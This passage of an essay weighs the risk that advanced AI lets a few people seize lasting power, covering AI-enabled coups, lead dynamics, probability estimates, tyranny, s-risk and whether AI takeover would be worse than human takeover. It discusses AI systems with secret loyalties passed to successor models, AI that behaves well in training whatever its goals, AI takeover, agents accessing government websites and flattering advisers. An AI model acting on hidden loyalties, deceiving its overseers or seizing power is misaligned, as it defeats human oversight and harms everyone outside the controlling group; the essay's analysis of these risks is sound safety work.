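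Sharing AI models would not necessarily restore workers' bargaining power. If a thousand rival companies all replaced their workers with AI, no single company would dominate, but the workers would still have no labour to withhold. For this problem, a share of the profits or a say in decisions would probably help more than access to a model.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

An intelligence explosion would give an extra advantage to whoever was ahead when it began. Better AI does better research, which produces even better AI. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before, so progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder.

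Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the research that AI can do in a month, and the next doubling takes d times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the one before. If d is 3 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take nine months and thirteen and a half, so progress slows down. If d is 1.5, they take four and a half months and just under three and a half, so progress speeds up. At that rate, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 24 months. That is impossible, so something must stop the process earlier, but AI capability could grow a great deal before then.

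Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. If capability doubled every six months, the leader would always be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. With d at 1.5, the leader would be about 1.7 times as capable after a year, 3.9 times after 20 months and 28 times after 23 months.

Rapid growth at a constant rate would not have this effect. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* cites what it calls a conservative estimate from the research organisation Forethought that total research capability would grow about fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers. At that rate, a three-month lead would mean having about 1.5 times a rival's capability, which is useful but hardly enough to overpower a country.

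Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. But she sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than anything its competitors had.

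Cotra argues that just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI that finds software flaws, commits fraud or controls drones. If one company's AI were far ahead, no other AI could provide that protection, and people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company might sell its AI to the army and the police but keep it ultimately loyal to the company. Or it might sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

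Several things could prevent a decisive lead. The difficulty of finding new research ideas may rise too quickly, which in the model means that d is above 2. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips would soon have many of them waiting to run experiments. Factories and weapons take time to build, however good the designs are. A government could also intervene if it understood what was happening soon enough.

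Rivals could also steal the leader's work. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would be unable to slow down even if their models were going badly wrong. But good security also protects the leading company's advantage, which is a problem if that company is the main threat. Christiano's proposal therefore makes most sense to people who fear a reckless race more than they fear its winner.

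### AI-enabled coups

A group with a large lead would still have to turn it into political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence. They think that the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

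They identify three risk factors, one of which is AI that openly puts a leader's orders first. A head of state could insist that military AI obey them personally, whatever the law required, and an emergency or an arms race might make this look reasonable. Even if the army never used such AI, it could do harm in government offices by making surveillance, censorship and propaganda much cheaper. After a coup, the new ruler could also use it to replace loyal supporters, who in ordinary dictatorships are often the people best placed to remove the dictator.

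Another risk factor is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group. Such a system would resemble a human spy, except that a few compromised systems could pass their loyalty on to a whole AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the heads of AI companies. If a chief executive had already replaced the research staff with loyal AI, that AI could make the next generation secretly loyal without any other person knowing. Officials and foreign governments might also try to introduce secret loyalties, but they would have to get past more people.

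The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A small group might be the only people with superhuman help in persuasion, planning or developing weapons. They could use it to gain power gradually until a coup became feasible, while everyone else tried to respond with weaker AI or none. Anthropic and OpenAI already have much stronger models than the ones they sell, so some exclusive access exists, and the risk depends on how large the gap becomes.

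Wider access to AI would reduce only some of these risks. It would fairly directly address the risk of a small group having exclusive access, since opponents of a coup could use similar systems to detect and resist it. It would do little about a president who lawfully commands an automated army. And if a company could hide a loyalty to itself in a model, giving everyone that model would extend the company's influence unless outsiders found the loyalty first.

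Coups in mature democracies have almost never happened, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and democracies seldom become dictatorships. This is a good reason to doubt that a few people will take control. But those democracies had human soldiers and officials, so their record is a better guide to the next few years than to a time when armies run on AI. Rulers may not need to automate a whole army either, because a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

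In a LessWrong summary of their report, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start by taking over the leading AI country. A coup in a country with mediocre AI would be terrible for its citizens, but the rest of the world could probably still resist.

### Power through wealth and information

The wealth from AI is already unusually concentrated. In *Fourteen to One*, Herbst (2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. At the close on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, an average of roughly $82 million per person. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, an average of roughly $9,600 per family.

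Those 5,300 people do not govern anybody, and they don't all want the same things. But 80,000 Hours describes a more extreme possibility, in which one company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI comes to earn more than everyone else combined. Suppose a company earned 1 per cent of world income and its income doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. It would overtake the rest of the world in about seven years and have 99 per cent of all income after about 14.

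This would be difficult because the company would need land, energy and minerals that other people own, and governments could tax it, break it up or seize its data centres long before year seven. Rivals would probably catch up too. 80,000 Hours calls all the economic routes it describes speculative, including one in which the leader in AI also claims and defends resources in space.

A small group could also gain power if other people did not understand what was happening. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their strongest systems secret, and events could move so fast that only people with the best AI could follow them. Many people may also come to depend on AI for advice. If that advice slightly favoured the company that built the system, even by accident, public opinion could gradually shift towards the company's interests.

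There is some evidence that AI persuasion will matter. The EuroSafeAI author cites a British government study which found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers. It's less clear how much more persuasive they can become. 80,000 Hours allows that people's defences may already be quite good, and doubts that misleading people would be enough on its own to produce extreme power concentration. But it could keep people from noticing a power grab in time to stop it.

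Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the report on coups, described a version of this to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. People go along with it because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses investments and shapes what everyone hears and believes. No one announces a coup, so it is hard to say when citizens should have started to resist.

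### The 23 per cent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend.

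To get this figure, nonplus divided the risk into routes and gave each a probability. The probabilities combine direct gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. The model may help keep the numbers consistent, but it can't make them more reliable than the guesses that went into it. In the same post, nonplus says the ranges are wide.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government working with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. These are less likely, nonplus argues, because the company's own government could notice the threat and intervene.

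A legislator needs the chance without the two conditions. Assume that superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that if it does, alignment has a 60 per cent chance of being good enough. Then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. The part that comes from company leaders alone is about 4 per cent. The first two numbers are assumptions chosen for this calculation, and other reasonable people would choose very different ones.

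| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people in control, if both | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 19% |

Surveys don't settle how likely superintelligence is. Top AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, according to 80,000 Hours, but in the same survey the date for automating all human occupations was 2116. Anyone who took the later date seriously would put the chance of superintelligence below 0.8, perhaps below 0.5. But the survey predates the rapid progress of 2026. Patel reports that Christiano now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

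Opinions on alignment are even further apart. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The overall odds could be better, since several approaches might work together, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. In *The Problem*, which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The 0.05 in the table roughly represents a view like theirs. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who has put the danger at 10 per cent over 20 years on one occasion and at more than 50 per cent on another.

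A low overall figure can therefore be bad news. In the row with 1 per cent, a few people are unlikely to take control mainly because nobody is likely to have control. Raising the chance of alignment from 0.6 to 0.8, with the other starting numbers unchanged, increases the chance of rule by fewer than 25 people from 11 to about 15 per cent. As noted earlier, better alignment also makes AI more useful to a would-be ruler.

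The calculation also leaves out every case in which one of the conditions fails. For example, an AGI well short of superintelligence might be enough for a coup. If the chance of extreme concentration in those cases were 3 per cent, the total would rise to between 12 and 13 per cent. A ruling party with 200 members would not count either, because nonplus sets the limit at 25 people.

Other writers give much higher estimates. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default at more than 50 per cent, partly on the basis of a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The post also says that it is likely to be wrong in specific ways. Stable autocracy is a broader outcome than control of the whole future by fewer than 25 people, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. Even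 so, the gap between them suggests that such estimates depend heavily on who makes them.

Few people work on this question, and some of them work together. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls her profile one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. She is a researcher at Forethought, whose newsletter carried the 23 per cent estimate, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. For practical purposes, an estimate between 1 and 20 per cent seems defensible.

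### Why power might stay spread by default

Competition between AI companies is the strongest reason to choose a figure near the bottom of that range. The technologist Ramez Naam argues for "plural AI", meaning many models in many hands. In his interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he disputes the common belief that one company must eventually win.

Naam's economic argument starts from the software industry. An operating system locks people in because their programs may not run on a competing one, and each new user gives programmers another reason to write for the system that is already popular. Language models don't lock customers in this way. A customer can send the same plain-English request to a different company, so switching can continue to take almost no money or effort. If one company raises its prices or abuses its position, its customers can leave. Naam thinks that several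 competing companies are much less risky than one, even if all of them keep their weights closed, and that open-weight models further reduce the chance of monopoly.

This describes the present market quite well. But training a frontier model costs a great deal while each additional copy costs very little, and industries with costs like that often end up with few suppliers, even if customers can switch freely. So far the market has been large enough to support several companies, but that could change if training costs keep rising faster than revenue.

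Cheap models also don't guarantee that wealth and power will be widely spread. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) agree that new frontier models become commodities within months, but conclude that lasting wealth will go to whoever holds the scarce positions that AI has to pass through before anyone can use it. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent, and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate for such a position, given the market shares that Stead and Hobbs report for Nvidia and TSMC.

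The more serious objection is that customers can only switch between models that are for sale. A company that kept its best AI for itself could lose every customer and still have the most capable workforce in the world. Cotra agrees with Naam on most of the facts about the current market, but she expects competition to stop protecting people if AI research suddenly accelerates. Naam is probably right that rivals will keep one another in check if progress stays gradual, but the fact that ChatGPT and Claude were interchangeable in 2026 will offer little protection if progress is explosive.

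An intelligence explosion may never happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that AI may reach a low ceiling in skills such as persuasion, or that automated research may speed up progress only a little. These possibilities deserve some weight, but less than in 2025, because Amodei now attributes a drastic acceleration to AI systems that help build their successors.

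Most powerful people also have good reasons to resist a takeover. Generals, billionaires and senators would have a lot to lose, as would rival companies and foreign governments. AI could help ordinary citizens defend themselves too. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that people could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. This would help only if people could trust the agents, and Page also describes a bad outcome resembling George Orwell's *1984*.

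80,000 Hours notes that if people doubted that advanced AI was reliably aligned, someone planning to seize power with it would also have to worry that it might act against them. This worry is a real deterrent, but an uncomfortable one to rely on, because it lasts only while alignment is unsolved or people believe it is.

States have the most direct means of stopping a company. They control the police and the courts, and they can cut off its electricity or take over its data centres. But they may not want to use these powers. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. In the same week OpenAI confirmed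 that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. That could increase the overall risk, since on nonplus's figures routes involving a head of government carry more of the risk than routes involving a company leader alone. A legislature that gives the executive new authority over AI therefore needs to keep enough power, and enough access to good AI, to take that authority back.

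## Judging the harm, up to suffering on a very large scale

Whether a 10 per cent chance of rule by a few people is alarming depends on how they would rule. In the earlier model of the choice between control and timing, C was the value of a world under narrow control, and the result depended heavily on whether C was 20 or −50.

Four kinds of harm could lower C. From least to most severe, and from strongest to weakest evidence, they are the loss of political voice, a narrow set of values imposed on the future, tyranny, and s-risk (the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history).

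Losing political voice is part of what extreme power concentration means, so this harm needs hardly any evidence. The loss would matter even under a fairly competent government. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. People who can't criticise their rulers or vote them out lose that protection.

A narrow set of values could do harm even under a kind ruler. Suppose a conscientious king in 1700 had fixed the world's laws for ever. He might well have kept slavery, and nobody could have corrected him later. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses risks permanently keeping errors that people can't yet see. The evidence for this is indirect but broad. Most societies have at some time approved of things that appalled their descendants.

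The harm done by tyranny is well documented, though death tolls understate it. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, far fewer than Stalin or Mao did. But nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and it runs a network of prison camps where guards torture inmates. South Koreans are more than 20 times richer. The form of government probably explains much of that gap, though the two countries also had different allies and trading partners.

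S-risk has no precedent, so the case for taking it seriously rests on what cruel rulers have done with limited means and on what some people say they would like to do.

### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe the most dangerous rulers using four personality traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little interest in morality.
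- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits tend to occur together, and mild versions are common. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people who have at least some of them to a very high degree.

They give several reasons why such people often reach the top. Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to want power and fame more than others do, and a talent for manipulation helps them get both. Where the rule of law has broken down, anyone unwilling to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage. Some studies suggest that people with these traits are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

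Other people are also bad at spotting malevolent people. Clinicians mostly diagnose people who have committed crimes or whose lives have fallen apart, so they may never see a malevolent person with good self-control. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Churchill also thought he could trust Stalin, even though he knew Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler.

Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film of the hangings over and over.

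Althaus and Baumann doubt that the atrocities would have happened under any leader of those regimes, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. The comparison is useful, although the Soviet Union had also changed by the time they led it. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge a bias in the record, since historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. They say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as wars between great powers, is fairly weak.

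Advanced AI could multiply the harm a malevolent leader does. Stalin needed interrogators and camp guards, and he eventually died. With AGI to do their work, and perhaps a way of copying his mind into a computer, he might have needed no human helpers and lived indefinitely. A malevolent head of an AI project would also be more likely to ignore warning signs, and so to build a misaligned system by accident. Malevolent people also make threats more readily, which makes any conflict between AI-equipped powers more likely to end badly.

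### Fanatics who think cruelty is right

People without cruel personalities can also do cruel things, and many of those who carried out the worst atrocities were certain that they were doing good. A later essay on ideological fanaticism, which shares an author with the work on malevolence, defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King, for example, held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

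The essay finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It starts from 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths. They include the Taiping Rebellion, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in 19th-century China, and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which the essay attributes mainly to geopolitical competition and greed, respectively.

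The result depends partly on which cases the list includes. It covers intentional mass killing but not accidental famines or pandemics, and it splits the Second World War into three entries. An earlier starting date would have added the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which were run largely for profit and each killed more than 15 million people.

One reader objected that a list of intentional killings is bound to be full of fanatics. The authors answered that people also kill on purpose for land, resources or personal glory, as the two exceptions show. They chose intentional deaths because technology may one day let rulers prevent hunger and disease, after which the future would depend mostly on what rulers want. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves out rulers who let people die because they don't care, and a ruler who no longer needs anyone's labour could easily be one of them.

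A sociologist of Chinese-Indonesian background raised a different objection, that confident, apparently rational ideologies can be just as deadly. In 1965–66, Indonesian anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. The authors blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. Another reader pointed out that communists make the same excuse for Stalin.

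The paper's best answer is that Western officials had to hide such operations from their own legislatures and voters, and that the press and the courts could later expose them. A state with one all-powerful party has abolished these safeguards, so it doesn't have to evade them. This answer also supports the case for broad control, because it implies that effective checks matter more than finding rulers with the right beliefs. One commenter made much the same point by asking who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical.

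Aligning an AI with a fanatic in power would only help the fanatic get what they wanted. Some researchers hope that an AI could instead serve the wishes its user would have after learning more and reflecting. But a fanatic's ideal self may be even more devout and unbending, and may regard changing one's mind as a sin.

### The wish to punish

The most direct evidence on s-risk comes from a survey in the same essay. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Participants said how far they agreed that, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. They also said how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserved to suffer it for ever.

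In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed with creating hell, chose "forever" when asked how long it should last, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent did. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25.

These numbers probably overstate the danger. People answer strange hypothetical questions carelessly, especially in paid online surveys, and many participants contradicted themselves. The samples didn't represent their countries, and "evil" may not translate well. Choosing an answer in a survey also doesn't mean that someone would act on it. But even if only one in a hundred of these people meant it, that would be roughly one adult in a thousand, and people who seek absolute power are not a random sample of adults.

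*Alignment to Evil* warns AI developers that a group able to aim a superintelligence at any target will choose what it thinks is good, and that everyone else will lose out unless the group is committed to the common good.

But spreading AGI would not necessarily reduce this risk. Suppose a tenth of people would torture their enemies for ever. If one randomly chosen person controlled the world's resources, there would be a 10 per cent chance that this person was a would-be torturer. If everyone had an equal share and could do as they liked with it, would-be torturers would control a tenth of the resources between them. Assuming the amount of torture grows in proportion to the resources torturers control, the expected amount is the same in both cases. A jointly made law against torture would reduce it if someone enforced the law. This favours sharing decisions about AGI over giving everyone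 their own AGI.

### How rule by a few could become permanent

Past tyrannies usually ended or softened. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists reasons for this, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. Popular revolt has seldom removed the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

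Lock-in means a state of affairs can no longer be reversed once established. AGI could make lock-in possible by removing the usual causes of change. A ruler with AI workers and soldiers would have little to fear from strikes or mutinies. If the ruler also controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to intervene.

A ruler's death might not end the regime either. Medical advances or a digital copy of the mind could keep a ruler alive, and even without them AI systems could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions. Software can copy instructions exactly, and several copies can check one another for changes. Human successors often change a ruler's policies. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, and after he died the old religion gradually returned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented this if he had been able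 to enforce stability.

A regime could last thousands of years without being perfectly stable. If it has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it will probably be gone within 35 years. If AI reduces that chance to 0.01 per cent, the regime has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

A cruel regime could last without ruling the whole world. North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but its weapons deter far richer countries from intervening. If advanced technology makes defence even easier, a cruel regime could survive indefinitely beside freer ones. Its neighbours might also decide that stopping what it does to its own people, or to minds inside its computers, isn't worth a war.

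Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that people can lock in much besides extinction. Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present actions on the very distant future. The effects of most attempts to shape that future have faded within years or centuries. New technology has often upset the balance of power, and AGI would bring new technology unusually fast. But Hutchinson accepts that AGI might make dictators immortal, and that intuitions formed in the present world may be a poor guide to one with superintelligence.

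In a reply, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50 per cent. He gave less than 1 per cent to an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. Both figures cover many events besides dictatorship, so neither is an estimate of how likely tyranny is to last. MacAskill also reported a survey of attendees at a summit on existential security, who ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power highest in priority among nine causes. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

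Hutchinson's doubts give legislators a reason not to treat permanent tyranny as certain after a successful coup, but little reason to accept the risk, because the usual ways of removing a tyrant are the ones AGI would weaken most.

### Whether rule by AI would be worse

If AI would rule better than a human dictator, helping people keep control of AI could do more harm than good. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note labelled rough and tentative.

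Davidson first compared the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and society still rewards it when people get away with it. Developers can watch AI systems much more closely than anyone can watch a person, and they work hard to reward kindness and honesty. Davidson therefore considered the AI models of early 2025 nicer than most people and expected this to continue, though he had some doubts about superhuman systems.

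The comparison should be between an AI and a person who would each seize power, not between the average AI and the average person, because most people would never try to take over the world. An AI that seized power would be one whose alignment had failed. Davidson thinks the failure might be partial. For example, developers might teach an AI to value human welfare but fail to teach it not to seize power to promote it. A person who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, and developers have no reason to train an AI to be either. Forethought's note also points out that an AI able to take over would have to be very capable, and so less likely to make catastrophic mistakes. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

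Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised strong objections under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several said which takeover would be worse depends on how hard alignment is. An AI that takes over may have decent values if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, good behaviour in training reveals very little about an AI's values, because a sufficiently clever system will behave well whatever its goals. Companies also increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which could produce drives that have nothing to do with kindness. Davidson's own note makes this last point.

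Another reader cited experiments in which a system learned the wrong goal. A system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers, presumably because the two appeared together in its training pictures. Researchers could work out that mistake, but the mistaken goals of a much more advanced system might make no sense to people.

The same reader argued that extinction is also more likely under AI rule, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. One reply was that past conquerors needed other people, so their behaviour is little evidence of what someone like Hitler would do if he could replace everyone he disliked with machines. But things may still improve as long as some people survive. MacAskill, in his exchange with Hutchinson, thinks humanity would probably survive an AI takeover too, because keeping people alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources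 and it would need only a slight reason to do so.

Events since early 2025, such as the swarm of hacking agents that Amodei described, have weakened Davidson's starting point that AIs are nicer than most people. The argument about human rulers has held up better. A human tyrant might do things out of hatred that an indifferent AI never would, though the AI might be more likely to leave nothing of value. Someone mainly concerned with preventing extreme suffering could therefore reasonably fear the human more, while someone mainly concerned with humanity's survival could reasonably fear the AI more.

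They could still agree on some measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, which makes both kinds of takeover less likely. This matters especially for preventing human takeover, because someone willing to steal a superintelligence would probably misuse it.

### The case for hope

A few people with absolute power might also rule well. Dictators often hurt people to keep their position or to take what others have. According to Forethought's note, a ruler who already controlled the world and had more wealth than they could use would have fewer reasons to hurt people, and might behave better once secure.

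Generosity would also require very little sacrifice. MacAskill estimates that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. A ruler would need to care only slightly about other people to give them a thousandth of the solar system's resources, which could make everyone alive extraordinarily rich.

Optimists add that most people are basically decent when life is easy, and that a secure ruler advised by an honest superintelligence would have an easier life than anyone in history. Over time, the ruler might learn more and come to care about more people. Some autocrats have ruled comparatively well even without such help. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who used his position to help bring in democracy.

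A reply under *Alignment to Evil* questions how long the ruler would remain psychologically human. Someone who merged their mind with a superintelligence might lose the human habit of changing their values after hearing a good argument. The ruler's concern for others could shrink as easily as grow, and even if it grew, those people would have to survive long enough to benefit. An adviser, human or AI, that depends entirely on the ruler's approval may also resort to flattery and stop bringing unwelcome news.

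Historians could test the idea by checking whether monarchs who had no real fear of being deposed were kinder than those who did. The test would only be partial, because AI could make a ruler more secure than any monarch has ever been.

The estimate of C should therefore include good rulers as well as bad ones. Suppose two-thirds of ordinary rulers would create a world worth 40 and one-third would be tyrants who create a world worth −50, for an average of 10. Suppose a ruler who creates suffering on a very large scale makes the world worth −1,000. These values are illustrative.

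| Chance that the ruler creates suffering on a very large scale | C |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 1% | about 0 |
| 5% | −41 |
| 11% | −101 |

Even in the first row, C is below 17, the threshold in the earlier model below which broadening control is worth more than an equal improvement in human control. In the last row, C is below −100, where better alignment alone would do harm. These results depend heavily on the choice of −1,000. At −10,000, a 1 per cent chance would be enough to bring C down to about −90. People who disagree about the priority of broad control may therefore be disagreeing about how to weigh a small chance of something unimaginably bad, which neither history nor surveys can settle.

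### How many people should hold power

Even if nobody in power were cruel, having more kinds of people in charge might produce a better future. A simple model gives a rough idea of how many people would be enough. It assumes that most people care mainly about their own lives and surroundings and would have no use for distant galaxies. A few idealists have the right values and would use those galaxies for the greatest good, while a few rivals would use them for something worthless. The two groups divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers, so the fraction of the possible value that humanity achieves equals the idealists' share of the two groups combined.

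If one person in 10,000 is an idealist and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected results are as follows.

| People holding power | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 8 billion | 50% |

A small group will probably contain no idealists. Once the group is large enough to contain several, adding more people makes little difference, because it adds rivals at the same rate as idealists.

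Larger groups can also fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on a shared moral project at a thousandth of a unit spent on their own favourite cause. Nobody would fund the project alone. But if 2,000 people agree to contribute one unit each, everyone gets a project worth two units to them. The deal is worthwhile with more than 1,000 contributors. Fanatics may refuse any such bargain, so the benefit depends on who holds power as well as how many do.

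Adding people for the sake of diversity has a downside if one person can ruin everything, perhaps by using advanced technology to destroy the accessible universe or by threatening to do so as blackmail. In the model, if between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people would do this, adding people helps only until about 10,000 share power. In other versions, the best number is nearer a million. The researcher who built them thinks the true optimum is probably higher, because the models leave out several benefits of sharing power.

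The models also treat the people in power as if they were chosen at random from all of humanity, but plotters are usually much more alike than that. A thousand employees of one company might be less diverse than a hundred people chosen by lot from around the world.

If this is roughly right, preventing a coup by ten people matters far more than reducing the influence of the richest million. But this conclusion concerns only how good the distant future is. The other eight billion people may still have a right to a say in it, and they could hardly rely on the richest million to protect their interests.

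Some writers would rely on better thinking rather than on involving more people in decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. This would avoid freezing current values. But people would have little recourse if the systems reached a terrible conclusion, and a ruler could design them to reach whatever conclusions he or she wanted.

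### Animals and digital minds

Broad human control of AGI would leave out every being that can't vote. Factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, and it flourishes in democracies. The essay on fanaticism describes factory farming as arguably the largest present-day moral catastrophe, though its list of atrocities omits it. If everyone had an equal say over superintelligence tomorrow, most people might well use it to produce cheaper meat.

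One commenter argued that the suffering of wild animals is already at least a thousand times worse than any tragedy caused by ideology. The commenter asked why a wish to preserve that suffering for aesthetic reasons should shape the distant future less than a wish to kill one's enemies. The essayists replied that people who value nature for its beauty don't want animals to suffer. If technology could remove the suffering and keep the wilderness, many of them would presumably accept that, whereas someone who wants victims to suffer would not. This is a good reason to regard cruelty as the harder problem. But farmed animals suffer on an enormous scale without anyone wanting them to, so the absence of cruelty gives little protection against suffering.

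Digital minds, meaning AI systems or copies of human brains that can feel, might be in an even worse position. Nobody knows whether any AI system can feel now, and people may still disagree about it long after some can. A company could have billions of these systems working under conditions that would be intolerable if they can feel. An owner could also hurt digital minds in private, and wide ownership of powerful computers would give more people the chance to do so.

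If digital minds could vote, whoever could copy a mind a million times could win an election. Protecting digital minds by law seems more practical than giving them the vote. The essay on fanaticism suggests that the most important provision of any future constitution might be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Such a ban would cover torture, but it might not cover suffering that is a side effect of production on a farm or in a data centre.

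Broad control would still give animals and digital minds one advantage. Some people already care about animals, and a few care about digital minds. If many people shared power, those who care could campaign, buy land and computers to use as sanctuaries, or offer something in exchange for better treatment. Under a single ruler, the fate of every animal and digital mind would depend on whether that person cared about them.

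## Weighing the dangers of spreading powerful AI

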